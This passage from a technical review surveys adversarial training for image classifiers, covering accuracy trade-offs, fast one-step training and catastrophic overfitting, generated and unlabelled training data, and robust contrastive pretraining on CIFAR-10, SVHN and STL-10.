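Tsipras and colleagues had seen something close to the opposite. With few training images, especially on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy because it added variety to the data, as other kinds of augmentation do. With more images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. Both findings could be right, because the trend may depend on the range of dataset sizes tested. In a separate theoretical study, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, Min and colleagues found that for small perturbations the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. For perturbations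 large enough to change the correct answer, the gap never disappears. Min and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, so nobody has yet measured the full pattern on photographs.

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy on large datasets too if the perturbations are very small. *RobustART* (2021) tested a partial form of it with ε = 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet budget. The training made transformers more accurate on clean images but convolutional networks less accurate.

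A lack of data can limit robustness even when the classes are far apart. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies problems for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust linear classifier exists. With n training examples, ordinary learning can reach an error proportional to 1/n, regardless of the number of inputs, d. On some of these problems, the robust error of any learning method is at least proportional to d/n. So Yang and colleagues can be right that an accurate and robust classifier exists even if Raghunathan and colleagues are also right that there are too few images to find it.

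### Perturbations that change the right answer

Bartoldson and colleagues found that a perturbation within the budget can sometimes change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, which both of those accounts assume never happens. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on their best network and asked people to classify the images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked test set correctly, because roughly one image in ten no longer fits its label. In one example, people no longer agree that a picture labelled "horse" shows a horse.

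They estimate that the robust accuracy of networks levels off at about the same point. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, fitted a formula to the results and extrapolated it. The formula predicts a robust accuracy of around 90% with unlimited computation and unlimited perfect data.

The conflict exists for every classifier meant to agree with people on the affected images. The nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues would still label the altered horse a horse, and the benchmark would count that as correct. A network trained to do the same may become worse at recognising whatever the picture now resembles, which could explain part of the loss in clean accuracy.

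Changes in an image's apparent class can't explain all of the errors that classifiers make on attacked images. The attacked images came from a robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which such images fooled people more often than images computed on ordinary networks. Fewer images might change their apparent class if the attack used an ordinary network. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, still about 15 points below the level people reach.

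## What robustness costs in computation and data

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and needs far more images to reach a given accuracy. Researchers have sharply reduced the computation since 2019. They have obtained the extra images largely by generating them, but training on so many offsets much of that reduction.

### Counting the passes

With k attack steps, each batch needs k + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one. Training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with ten steps takes about 11 times as much. Label-free methods that run the same attack need the same extra computation per step. Once trained, a robust classifier takes no longer to classify an image than an ordinary one of the same design.

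This count is somewhat too high, because an attack step takes less computation than a training step. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the arithmetic, with one forward pass as the unit. An ordinary training step takes three units, because its backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An attack step takes two, because it needs no gradients for the weights and its backward pass therefore takes only one. They arrived at 27 units for TRADES with ten attack steps, or nine times ordinary training. By the same reckoning, plain PGD training takes 5.7 times as much computation as ordinary training when the attack has seven steps, and 7.7 times when it has ten.

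In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in 780 minutes without attacks. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes, 6.9 times as long. On ImageNet, adversarial training required more computing power than most groups had. One earlier team had used 128 GPUs to train against a 30-step attack, which took about 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

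### "Free" adversarial training

The backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also give the pixel gradient with almost no extra computation. After each pass, Shafahi and colleagues updated the weights, moved the perturbation by a full step of ε along the sign of the pixel gradient, and clipped it to the budget.

Free adversarial training gets only one attack step from each pass, so it trains on the same batch m times in a row, and the perturbation grows stronger with each repeat. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one.

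With m = 8, training took 785 minutes. The network reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. Seven-step PGD training gave 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.53% robust accuracy. With m = 2, clean accuracy was 91.45%, but robust accuracy was only about 33%.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, free training produced a ResNet-50 with 64.4% clean and 43.4% robust accuracy in about two days on four GPUs. It did less well at 4/255, where ordinary adversarial training with just two PGD steps took 3.5 times as long but was about four points more accurate on clean images and 4.5 points more accurate on attacked ones.

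### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM, which most researchers had abandoned as a training attack. Their one change was to start from a random point within the budget. The attack then takes a single step of 1.25ε and clips the result. Each batch needs two backward passes, so an epoch takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

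They also borrowed half-precision arithmetic from ordinary training, along with a learning rate that rises from zero and falls back within a few epochs. On one graphics card, their CIFAR-10 network reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes. Mądry and colleagues' code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

Most of that difference came from the training techniques and the smaller network rather than the attack. With the same techniques and network, seven-step PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and free training in 17.4 minutes, so the one-step attack alone sped up training by a factor of less than three. PGD training also gained more from a longer run. It reached 50.69% after 40 epochs and 69 minutes, while one-step training reached 46.06% after 30 epochs and 12 minutes.

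On ImageNet at 2/255, one-step training matched the 43% robust accuracy of free training and took 12 hours instead of 52 on the same machine, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

Because FGSM is a weak attack, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with an exact solver. With FGSM training, 96.8% of test images provably kept their correct label under every change of up to 0.1, compared with 96.7% with PGD training. The robustness of these small networks was therefore real and did not come from masked gradients.

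### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail abruptly, with accuracy under PGD dropping to almost zero within an epoch or two while accuracy under the one-step attack rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, which PGD fooled on every image, is an early example. Robust overfitting, by contrast, develops gradually, and the network stays robust on its training images.

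Small changes to the attack can decide whether it happens. Wong and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network in four ways and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Attack starts from | Step size | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

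In both failed runs, the attack nearly always moves each pixel value by the full budget, so a value of 120 usually becomes 112 or 128. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network learns to resist only those extreme values. Consistent with this, PGD perturbations against a collapsed network lie further inside the budget than those against a robust one.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) followed an FGSM-trained network batch by batch as it collapsed. Over 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. By then the training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

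Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. There is therefore almost no gradient to pull the weights back during training. This explains why a collapsed network rarely recovers, but it explains less well why the weights move that way initially.

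The simplest protection is to test the model with PGD after every epoch and stop training when accuracy under attack drops sharply. Wong and colleagues found that a five-step attack on one training batch was enough for this test. With early stopping, their first failed run reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but only 71.14% clean accuracy. A test attack that is too weak can miss the collapse. In Pan's run, accuracy rose to 86% during the collapse when measured with three steps of 2/255, which are too small to reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

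Other methods try to prevent the collapse. N-FGSM starts from noise larger than the budget, GradAlign penalises gradients that differ between neighbouring points, and NuAT penalises differences between the class scores of clean and attacked images. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained over 20 such methods under equal conditions. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer ResNet, averaged over three runs of 100 epochs:

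| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 32 |
| Free | 75.20 | 44.34 | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 94 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above 0% here because Pan and Yao kept each run's best checkpoint. FGSM with a random start was unreliable over this longer schedule, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this holds against PGD without weight averaging, but they used averaging for the fast methods, and PGD with averaging is still slightly ahead. NuAT comes within 0.4 points of PGD with averaging and takes 42% as long to train.

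Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. The reset needs a training method whose averaged weights stay robust, and it fails with plain FGSM. Pan combined it with a one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none collapsed, and the network reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, a quarter of a percentage point above PGD training, with roughly half the computation.

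### Updating a few of the weights

Training large pretrained networks also takes a lot of memory, because it stores a gradient and other running values for every weight. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, October 2026) introduced SAFT, which updates only a small share of the weights. SAFT runs one epoch of adversarial training, adds up the size of each weight's gradient, and selects the weights with the top 5% of totals in the network's main layers. It then trains only those weights.

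SAFT was compared on CIFAR-10 with full adversarial fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. All three methods started from ViT-B, a transformer with 85 million weights.

| Method | Weights trained | Clean | AutoAttack | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.2 million | 85.04 | 41.16 | 6.55 GiB | 1.118 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51 | 38.63 | 6.13 GiB | 1.629 |
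| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55 | 41.61 | 5.58 GiB | 1.114 |

On ViT-B, SAFT kept all of the robustness and used 15% less memory, but it lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy and saved no time, since the backward pass still computes every gradient. Two other transformers lost 2.1 and 2.7 points under AutoAttack. When a random 5% of the weights were updated instead of those SAFT selects, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 44.41% to 11.92%. SAFT is useful when memory is the bottleneck, and it could be combined with a faster attack to save time.

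### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, even on a simple problem that has a robust solution. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d input values,

x = yθ + noise.

The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise in every input is normal, with a standard deviation σ of at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

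One labelled example is enough for an ordinary classifier with at most 1% error. It uses the vector w = yx as its weights and predicts the sign of w·x for new inputs. For robust accuracy, the number of examples n has to grow:

c ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ C ε²√d,

where c and C are constants and ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. With fewer examples than the lower limit, every learning method does hardly better than guessing under attack. With the upper number, averaging the vectors yx gives a classifier with at most 1% robust error.

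A numerical example with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and entries of θ equal to +1 or −1 shows where the √d comes from. With one training example, a new input scores about 10,000 in favour of its true class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of them. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the score by 0.25 Σ|wᵢ|, about 10,200, and accuracy falls below one half. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise in the weights, and the attack then lowers the score by only about 3,800.

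When d is 100 million and σ is 50, one example still gives an accurate ordinary classifier. But it takes 100 examples to bring the noise in the weights back down to 5, where the attack is as damaging as it was with one example in the smaller problem. The number of examples has grown 100-fold, which is the square root of the 10,000-fold growth in the number of inputs.

The bound depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, as a model of MNIST's black and white pixels. Rounding each attacked value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Adding a threshold layer to real MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training images needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than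 robust accuracy.

### Generated training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Unlabelled photographs and image generators are two inexpensive sources of more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures in small steps. They trained it on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and specified the class of each picture it generated, so the new pictures came with labels and people didn't have to label any beyond the original 50,000.

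They then ran TRADES on batches in which 20% to 30% of the images were original and the rest were generated. The first row of the table shows an earlier network by Gowal and colleagues that used no generated images. An epoch is 50,000 images in every row.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 200 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
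| WideResNet-70-16 | 5 million | 800 | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 1,600 | 92.27 | 67.17 |

From the first row to the fourth, clean accuracy rises by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.5. The larger network adds two to four points of robust accuracy. Training also got longer from row to row, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the generated images. Without them, however, a run of that length would normally suffer from robust overfitting, which the images removed. Each epoch takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so 2,000 epochs take as much as 18,000 epochs of ordinary training.

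The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. The same network reached 66.11% with 100 million images from an older diffusion model, which is lower than its result with 5 million from the newer one.

A generator trained on 50,000 images can make up for a lack of images, evidently because those images hold information that adversarial training alone does not extract. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations. Pan and Yao warn that very large synthetic sets may blur the distinction between training and test data and so inflate robust accuracy. They excluded such images from their benchmark.

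### Scaling laws and the predicted limit

To find out how far this can go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to well over 200 training runs on generated CIFAR-10 images. For a perfect image generator, one of them gives the loss as

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images, each used once. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is roughly 1.26 − 0.75 L.

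For a network of 267 million weights, the size of WideResNet-70-16, trained on 50 million images, the three terms are 0.06, 0.17 and 0.48, which gives an accuracy of about 72%. Doubling the network adds 0.7 points, and doubling the images adds 1.9. Bartoldson and colleagues accordingly found that Wang, Pang and colleagues had used too large a network for their amount of computation. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, nearly a point higher than the larger network. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

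This law covers one family of networks and one kind of attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models, nearly all without adversarial training, on attacks with no size limit, such as coloured masks and changes of style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights with a 13.4-point drop. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't separate the two effects. They also can't be applied to small ℓ∞ perturbations.

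The constant 0.48 in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula remains however large N and D become, and it corresponds to the limit of about 90%. Reaching that limit would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate at 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and this one assumes that training methods do not improve. MeanSparse has already beaten their best network by 1.6 points without a larger training run.

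Only three people, all members of the research team, took part in the human study that seems to confirm the limit. Their average accuracy of 90.46% rests on the assumption that they would have recognised every attacked image that the network classified correctly. They also made mistakes on the clean versions of the images, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, had lost their original content. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human figure is 96.46%, a gap of 17 points.

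## Using unlabelled images: pseudo-labels and contrastive pretraining

Robust training needs more images than ordinary training, and collecting photographs usually costs much less than labelling them. Pseudo-label methods train a model on a small labelled set and use it to label the remaining images. Contrastive methods train an encoder on images alone and need labels only afterwards, to turn the encoder into a classifier.

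### Targets for images without labels

The second term of the TRADES loss needs no label. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used this in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* to train on unlabelled images. They called their method unsupervised adversarial training, a misleading name, because the method also needs a labelled set. It has two forms, which differ in the target they use for an unlabelled image.

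With online targets, the target is the model's own current prediction on the clean image:

L_online(θ) = average over unlabelled x of [ max over x′ of D(p_θ̂(x), p_θ(x′)) ].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and θ̂ is a copy of the current weights held constant during the update. Without the fixed copy, the model can bring this loss to zero by giving every class the same probability on every unlabelled image. Uesato and colleagues saw this happen, and accuracy on clean test images stayed close to chance.

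With fixed targets, a separate classifier first learns from the labelled images by ordinary training. It then assigns each unlabelled image a pseudo-label ŷ(x), which never changes:

L_fixed(θ) = average over unlabelled x of [ max over x′ of −log p_θ(ŷ(x) | x′) ].

This is the supervised recipe with ŷ in place of y. It relies on the fact that an ordinary classifier can be accurate with far fewer labels than a robust one needs.

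Suppose a two-class model gives an unlabelled picture a 0.7 probability of showing a cat, and 0.4 after the picture is attacked. The online loss is 0.18, and it reaches zero when the attacked picture also gets 0.7. With "cat" as a fixed target, the loss is 0.92, and training keeps pushing the attacked picture's probability towards 1.

In both cases the total loss is the supervised loss on the labelled images plus a weighted loss on the unlabelled ones. UAT++ combines both kinds of target.

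### The experiment with 4,000 labels

Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used up to 32,000 more without labels. For SVHN, they kept 1,000 labels and used up to 60,000 images without labels. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 (about 2.6/255) on SVHN.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
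|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images (UAT++) | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| The same images, all labelled | 55.5 | 86.2 |

The unlabelled images added 21.7 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, by the unrounded figures, and 18.4 on SVHN. True labels for the same images would have added 23.0 and 20.2 points, so the unlabelled images recovered about 94% of the possible gain on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. Uesato and colleagues give higher figures, "over 95%" in their summary and 97.6% and 97.9% in their results. The last two seem to be robust accuracy with unlabelled images divided by robust accuracy with true labels (54.1 / 55.5, for example), not shares of the gain.

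Online targets alone added 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN. Fixed targets did clearly better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, and the two did about equally well on SVHN. Reducing the number of labels from 2,000 to 1,000 lowered UAT++'s result on CIFAR-10 from 51.9% to 47.7%.

The 20-step attack is fairly weak. The best network in the same study had 63.65% robust accuracy against it but only 56.30% against a stronger attack. All three figures in each column are therefore probably too high, though the comparison between them should be less affected.

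### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, arrived independently at almost the same procedure as fixed targets. They called it robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss, giving the unlabelled images a chosen weight.

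Uesato and colleagues used plain adversarial cross-entropy in the last step instead of TRADES.

On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled images. Their network reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images improve robustness only if the network also trains on attacks.

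The unlabelled images also raised certified accuracy, which no stronger attack can lower, from 58.6% to 63.8% at 2/255. The certificates come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer.

SVHN has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled, so pseudo-labels can be compared directly with true labels. With a budget of 4/255, training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. The labelled set was large enough to train a very accurate pseudo-labeller, which may be why using pseudo-labels instead of true ones reduced robust accuracy less than in the experiment with 1,000 labels.

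Fixed pseudo-labels are still the usual approach. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) describes the same three steps and proposes shrinking the unlabelled set, because training on so many images is slow.

### Why unlabelled examples suffice in the Gaussian model

Both groups proved that unlabelled examples can replace labelled ones in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, x = yθ + noise. Training a robust classifier in this model requires averaging over many examples to reduce the noise in its weights. The averaging requires the sign y of each example, which an ordinary classifier trained on one labelled example can predict.

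The procedure takes w₁ = yx from the single labelled example. It gives each unlabelled example the pseudo-label ŷᵢ = sign(w₁·xᵢ) and uses the average of ŷᵢxᵢ as the final weights. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones bring robust error down to 1%, so the number of examples needed grows with ε and d at the same rate as when all of them are labelled.

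In the earlier numerical example, with d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the classifier trained on one example is right about 99.99% of the time, so ten unlabelled examples are practically as good as ten labelled ones.

Mistakes in the pseudo-labels raise the number of examples needed. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, at random, each correct one contributes θ to the average and each wrong one contributes −θ, so the average is θ/3 plus noise. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, so it is as accurate as it would be with correct labels if the noise is also three times smaller, which takes nine times as many examples.

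Errors in real pseudo-labels don't occur at random, because they depend on the noise in each example. Carmon and colleagues proved that the procedure still works in high dimensions, even if the ordinary classifier's average error is as high as a third. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the corresponding guarantee for labelled ones, though constants in such proofs are often loose.

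They also considered irrelevant examples that consist only of noise. If only a share α of the examples is relevant, the signal shrinks to αθ, and the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α². If half of the examples are irrelevant, training needs four times as many in total, including twice the original number of relevant ones.

### Wrong pseudo-labels and off-topic images

Real networks also tolerate many wrong pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues trained pseudo-labellers on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, with error rates from 48% down to 7%. The robust accuracy of the network trained on the pseudo-labels hardly changed for error rates up to 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than the best network achieved without unlabelled images. In ordinary training with pseudo-labels, each extra point of label error lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

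Their explanation is that the unlabelled images mainly teach stability. A picture of a cat with the pseudo-label "dog" teaches the network the wrong class, but it still trains the network to give one answer throughout the permitted region. Instability is also the larger source of error. Mądry and colleagues' network got about 13% of clean images wrong, and attacks made it misclassify roughly another 40%.

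Images that belong to none of the classes do more harm. Both groups took their unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built from web searches for 75,062 words. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that collection. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and images, so researchers can no longer get new images from the official source.

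With 4,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues reached 48.6% robust accuracy using 32,000 images from this collection, 5.5 points lower than with CIFAR-10's own images. They then used all the CIFAR-10 labels and added larger sets of images from the collection. To choose these, they found images whose search words matched the ten classes and picked those that a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled most confidently. The table compares the results with those of TRADES on the same 34-layer wide ResNet. The strong attack targets each wrong class in turn, with 20 random starts.

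| Added images | Clean | 20-step attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92 | 57.11 | 52.58 |
| 100,000 | 86.04 | 59.41 | 52.64 |
| 200,000 | 85.85 | 62.18 | 53.35 |
| 500,000 | 78.34 | 58.04 | 48.99 |

The largest selection lowered clean accuracy by more than six points, which the researchers attribute to off-topic images. Under the strong attack, even the best selection added only 0.8 points. The researchers reached 56.30% with 200,000 images and a 106-layer network, after finding that the smaller networks no longer fitted their training images well. Part of that improvement may come from the network's depth.

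Carmon and colleagues did benefit from 500,000 images from the same collection. Their selection classifier had an eleventh class for images that fit none of the other ten. This better filter is a likely reason they succeeded, although the two studies differ in other ways. When they diluted their selection with random images so that only half were relevant, training on it still improved robustness. They also found that 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000.

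### Comparing images instead of classes

Contrastive learning replaces the question of which class an image belongs to with the question of which two pictures come from the same original. SimCLR, the version most robust methods build on, makes two altered copies, or views, of every image by random cropping, mirroring and changes of colour. An encoder and a small extra network, the projector, turn each view into a vector. For a view with vector z, the loss is

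ℓ = −log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σₘ exp(cos(z, zₘ)/τ) ) ],

where z⁺ belongs to the other view of the same image, the zₘ belong to views of other images in the batch, and the "temperature" τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. This is ordinary cross-entropy with every image as a class of its own. CLIP's training uses the same principle, but with an image and its caption as the matching pair.

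For example, with τ = 0.5 and two other views in the batch, a view whose cosine similarity is 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 and 0 with the others has a loss of 0.41.

An attacker can raise this loss with PGD as before. If a perturbation lowers the view's cosine with its partner to 0.4 and raises its cosine with another picture from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.98. The encoder now places the view closer to the other picture than to its partner, and the attack needed no label for either picture. Training then adjusts the weights to move the attacked view back toward its partner.

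### From RoCL to ASTrA

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) introduced this attack in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, as part of a method called RoCL. RoCL attacks one view of each image and trains the encoder to produce similar representations for the attacked view, its clean version and the other clean view. They believed it was the first method for training a robust network without any labels.

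Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, compared three arrangements: attacking both views, attacking only one, and computing one loss for a clean pair and another for an attacked pair. The last worked best, and they called their method ACL. Clean and attacked images produce activations with different means and spreads, so ACL keeps separate batch normalisation for each and shares all other weights. The finished encoder uses the batch normalisation for attacked images. Pretraining takes 1,000 epochs with a five-step attack.

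ACL uses the same strong alterations as SimCLR, including crops that may keep as little as a tenth of the picture. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, traced much of ACL's weakness to these alterations. Strong alterations help an encoder learn what images have in common, but they also make the training images unlike the test images. They can even make images from different classes identical, as when two CIFAR-10 pictures with black areas both yield an entirely black crop. Alterations of a fixed medium strength reached only 41.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.23% for supervised training.

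The method, DynACL, starts with augmentation at full strength and reduces it by a twentieth every 50 epochs. It also shifts weight from the clean loss to the adversarial loss. Both weights start at 1, and by the end the clean weight is about 0.37 and the adversarial weight about 1.63. An extended version, DynACL++, then clusters the images with its own encoder and trains with TRADES for a few epochs, using the clusters as pseudo-labels. ACL's 37.62% rises to 45.04% with the schedule alone, 43.24% with the clusters alone and 46.46% with both.

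*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) separates self-supervised learning from adversarial training. Its method, DeACL, first trains an encoder by ordinary self-supervised learning, then adversarially trains another network to reproduce the encoder's output, which serves as a label. FARE, covered in the next section, applies the same idea to CLIP.

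*ASTrA* (Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network to choose the attack for each image. The network picks a step size from 1/255 to 6/255, a number of steps from 3 to 14 and a budget from 3/255 to 15/255. Gradients can't pass through a choice from a list, so the second network learns by trial and error, using a reward that increases as the adversarial contrastive loss rises and decreases as the clean contrastive loss rises. ASTrA also adds a loss that compares clean views with attacked views directly.

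Random attack settings raised ACL's robust accuracy by only half a point, while ASTrA raised it by almost nine. Chhipa and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the chosen attacks, but ASTrA also changes the loss and the projector. When they tested the parts separately after full fine-tuning, the extra loss added 0.77 points to ACL, the chosen attacks added 1.31, and the two together added 1.57.

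### The gap to supervised training

Testing a contrastive encoder's accuracy requires a classifier on top. Researchers use three protocols, all of which need labels:

- *Standard linear fine-tuning* freezes the encoder and trains a linear layer on clean labelled images.
- *Adversarial linear fine-tuning* does the same with attacked labelled images.
- *Adversarial full fine-tuning* uses the encoder only as a starting point and trains the whole network on attacked labelled images.

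The table shows results that Chhipa and colleagues compiled for an 18-layer ResNet. "Linear" means standard linear fine-tuning and "full" means adversarial full fine-tuning. All columns except the first give accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The supervised row shows results for plain PGD training.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 clean, linear | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, full | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, full |
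|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84.35 | 46.23 | 48.96 | 23.27 | 22.16 |
| RoCL | 77.90 | 26.12 | 47.88 | 8.72 | 22.28 |
| ACL | 79.32 | 37.62 | 49.27 | 15.68 | 23.63 |
| DeACL | 80.17 | 45.31 | 50.39 | 20.34 | 25.48 |
| DynACL | 77.41 | 45.04 | 50.54 | 19.25 | 25.05 |
| ASTrA | 80.54 | 46.40 | 50.84 | 21.34 | 26.10 |

With a linear layer on top of the pretrained network, RoCL trailed supervised adversarial training by 20 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the later ASTrA matched supervised training. Supervised training still leads ASTrA by almost four points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 1.9 points in robust accuracy and nearly six in clean accuracy.

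The supervised baseline is also rather weak. Wang and colleagues' plain PGD training reached 25.02% on CIFAR-100 with a similar network, and Pan and Yao's PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% on CIFAR-10. ASTrA scores below those figures with a linear layer and at most about a point above them after full fine-tuning, despite 1,000 epochs of pretraining. DynACL's pretraining took 29 hours on one graphics card.

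Most of the differences between encoders disappear after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, RoCL and ASTrA are 20 points apart with a linear layer but only three points apart after full fine-tuning. The exact size of the second gap is uncertain, because Luo and colleagues report 45.02% for the fine-tuned RoCL. Much of the robustness after full fine-tuning therefore comes from the labelled adversarial training at that stage. Similarly, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that, among encoders pretrained without attacks, self-supervised ones were more robust than supervised ones with a linear layer, but full fine-tuning removed most of the advantage.

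The measured benefit is much greater on a third dataset, STL-10, where DynACL reaches 46.59% robust accuracy with a linear layer and supervised training reaches only 29.21%. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled training images (*Self-supervised Adversarial Training*, 2019), and supervised training can use only the labelled ones. The result is therefore good evidence for using unlabelled images when labels are scarce, but little evidence of which training method is better on equal data.

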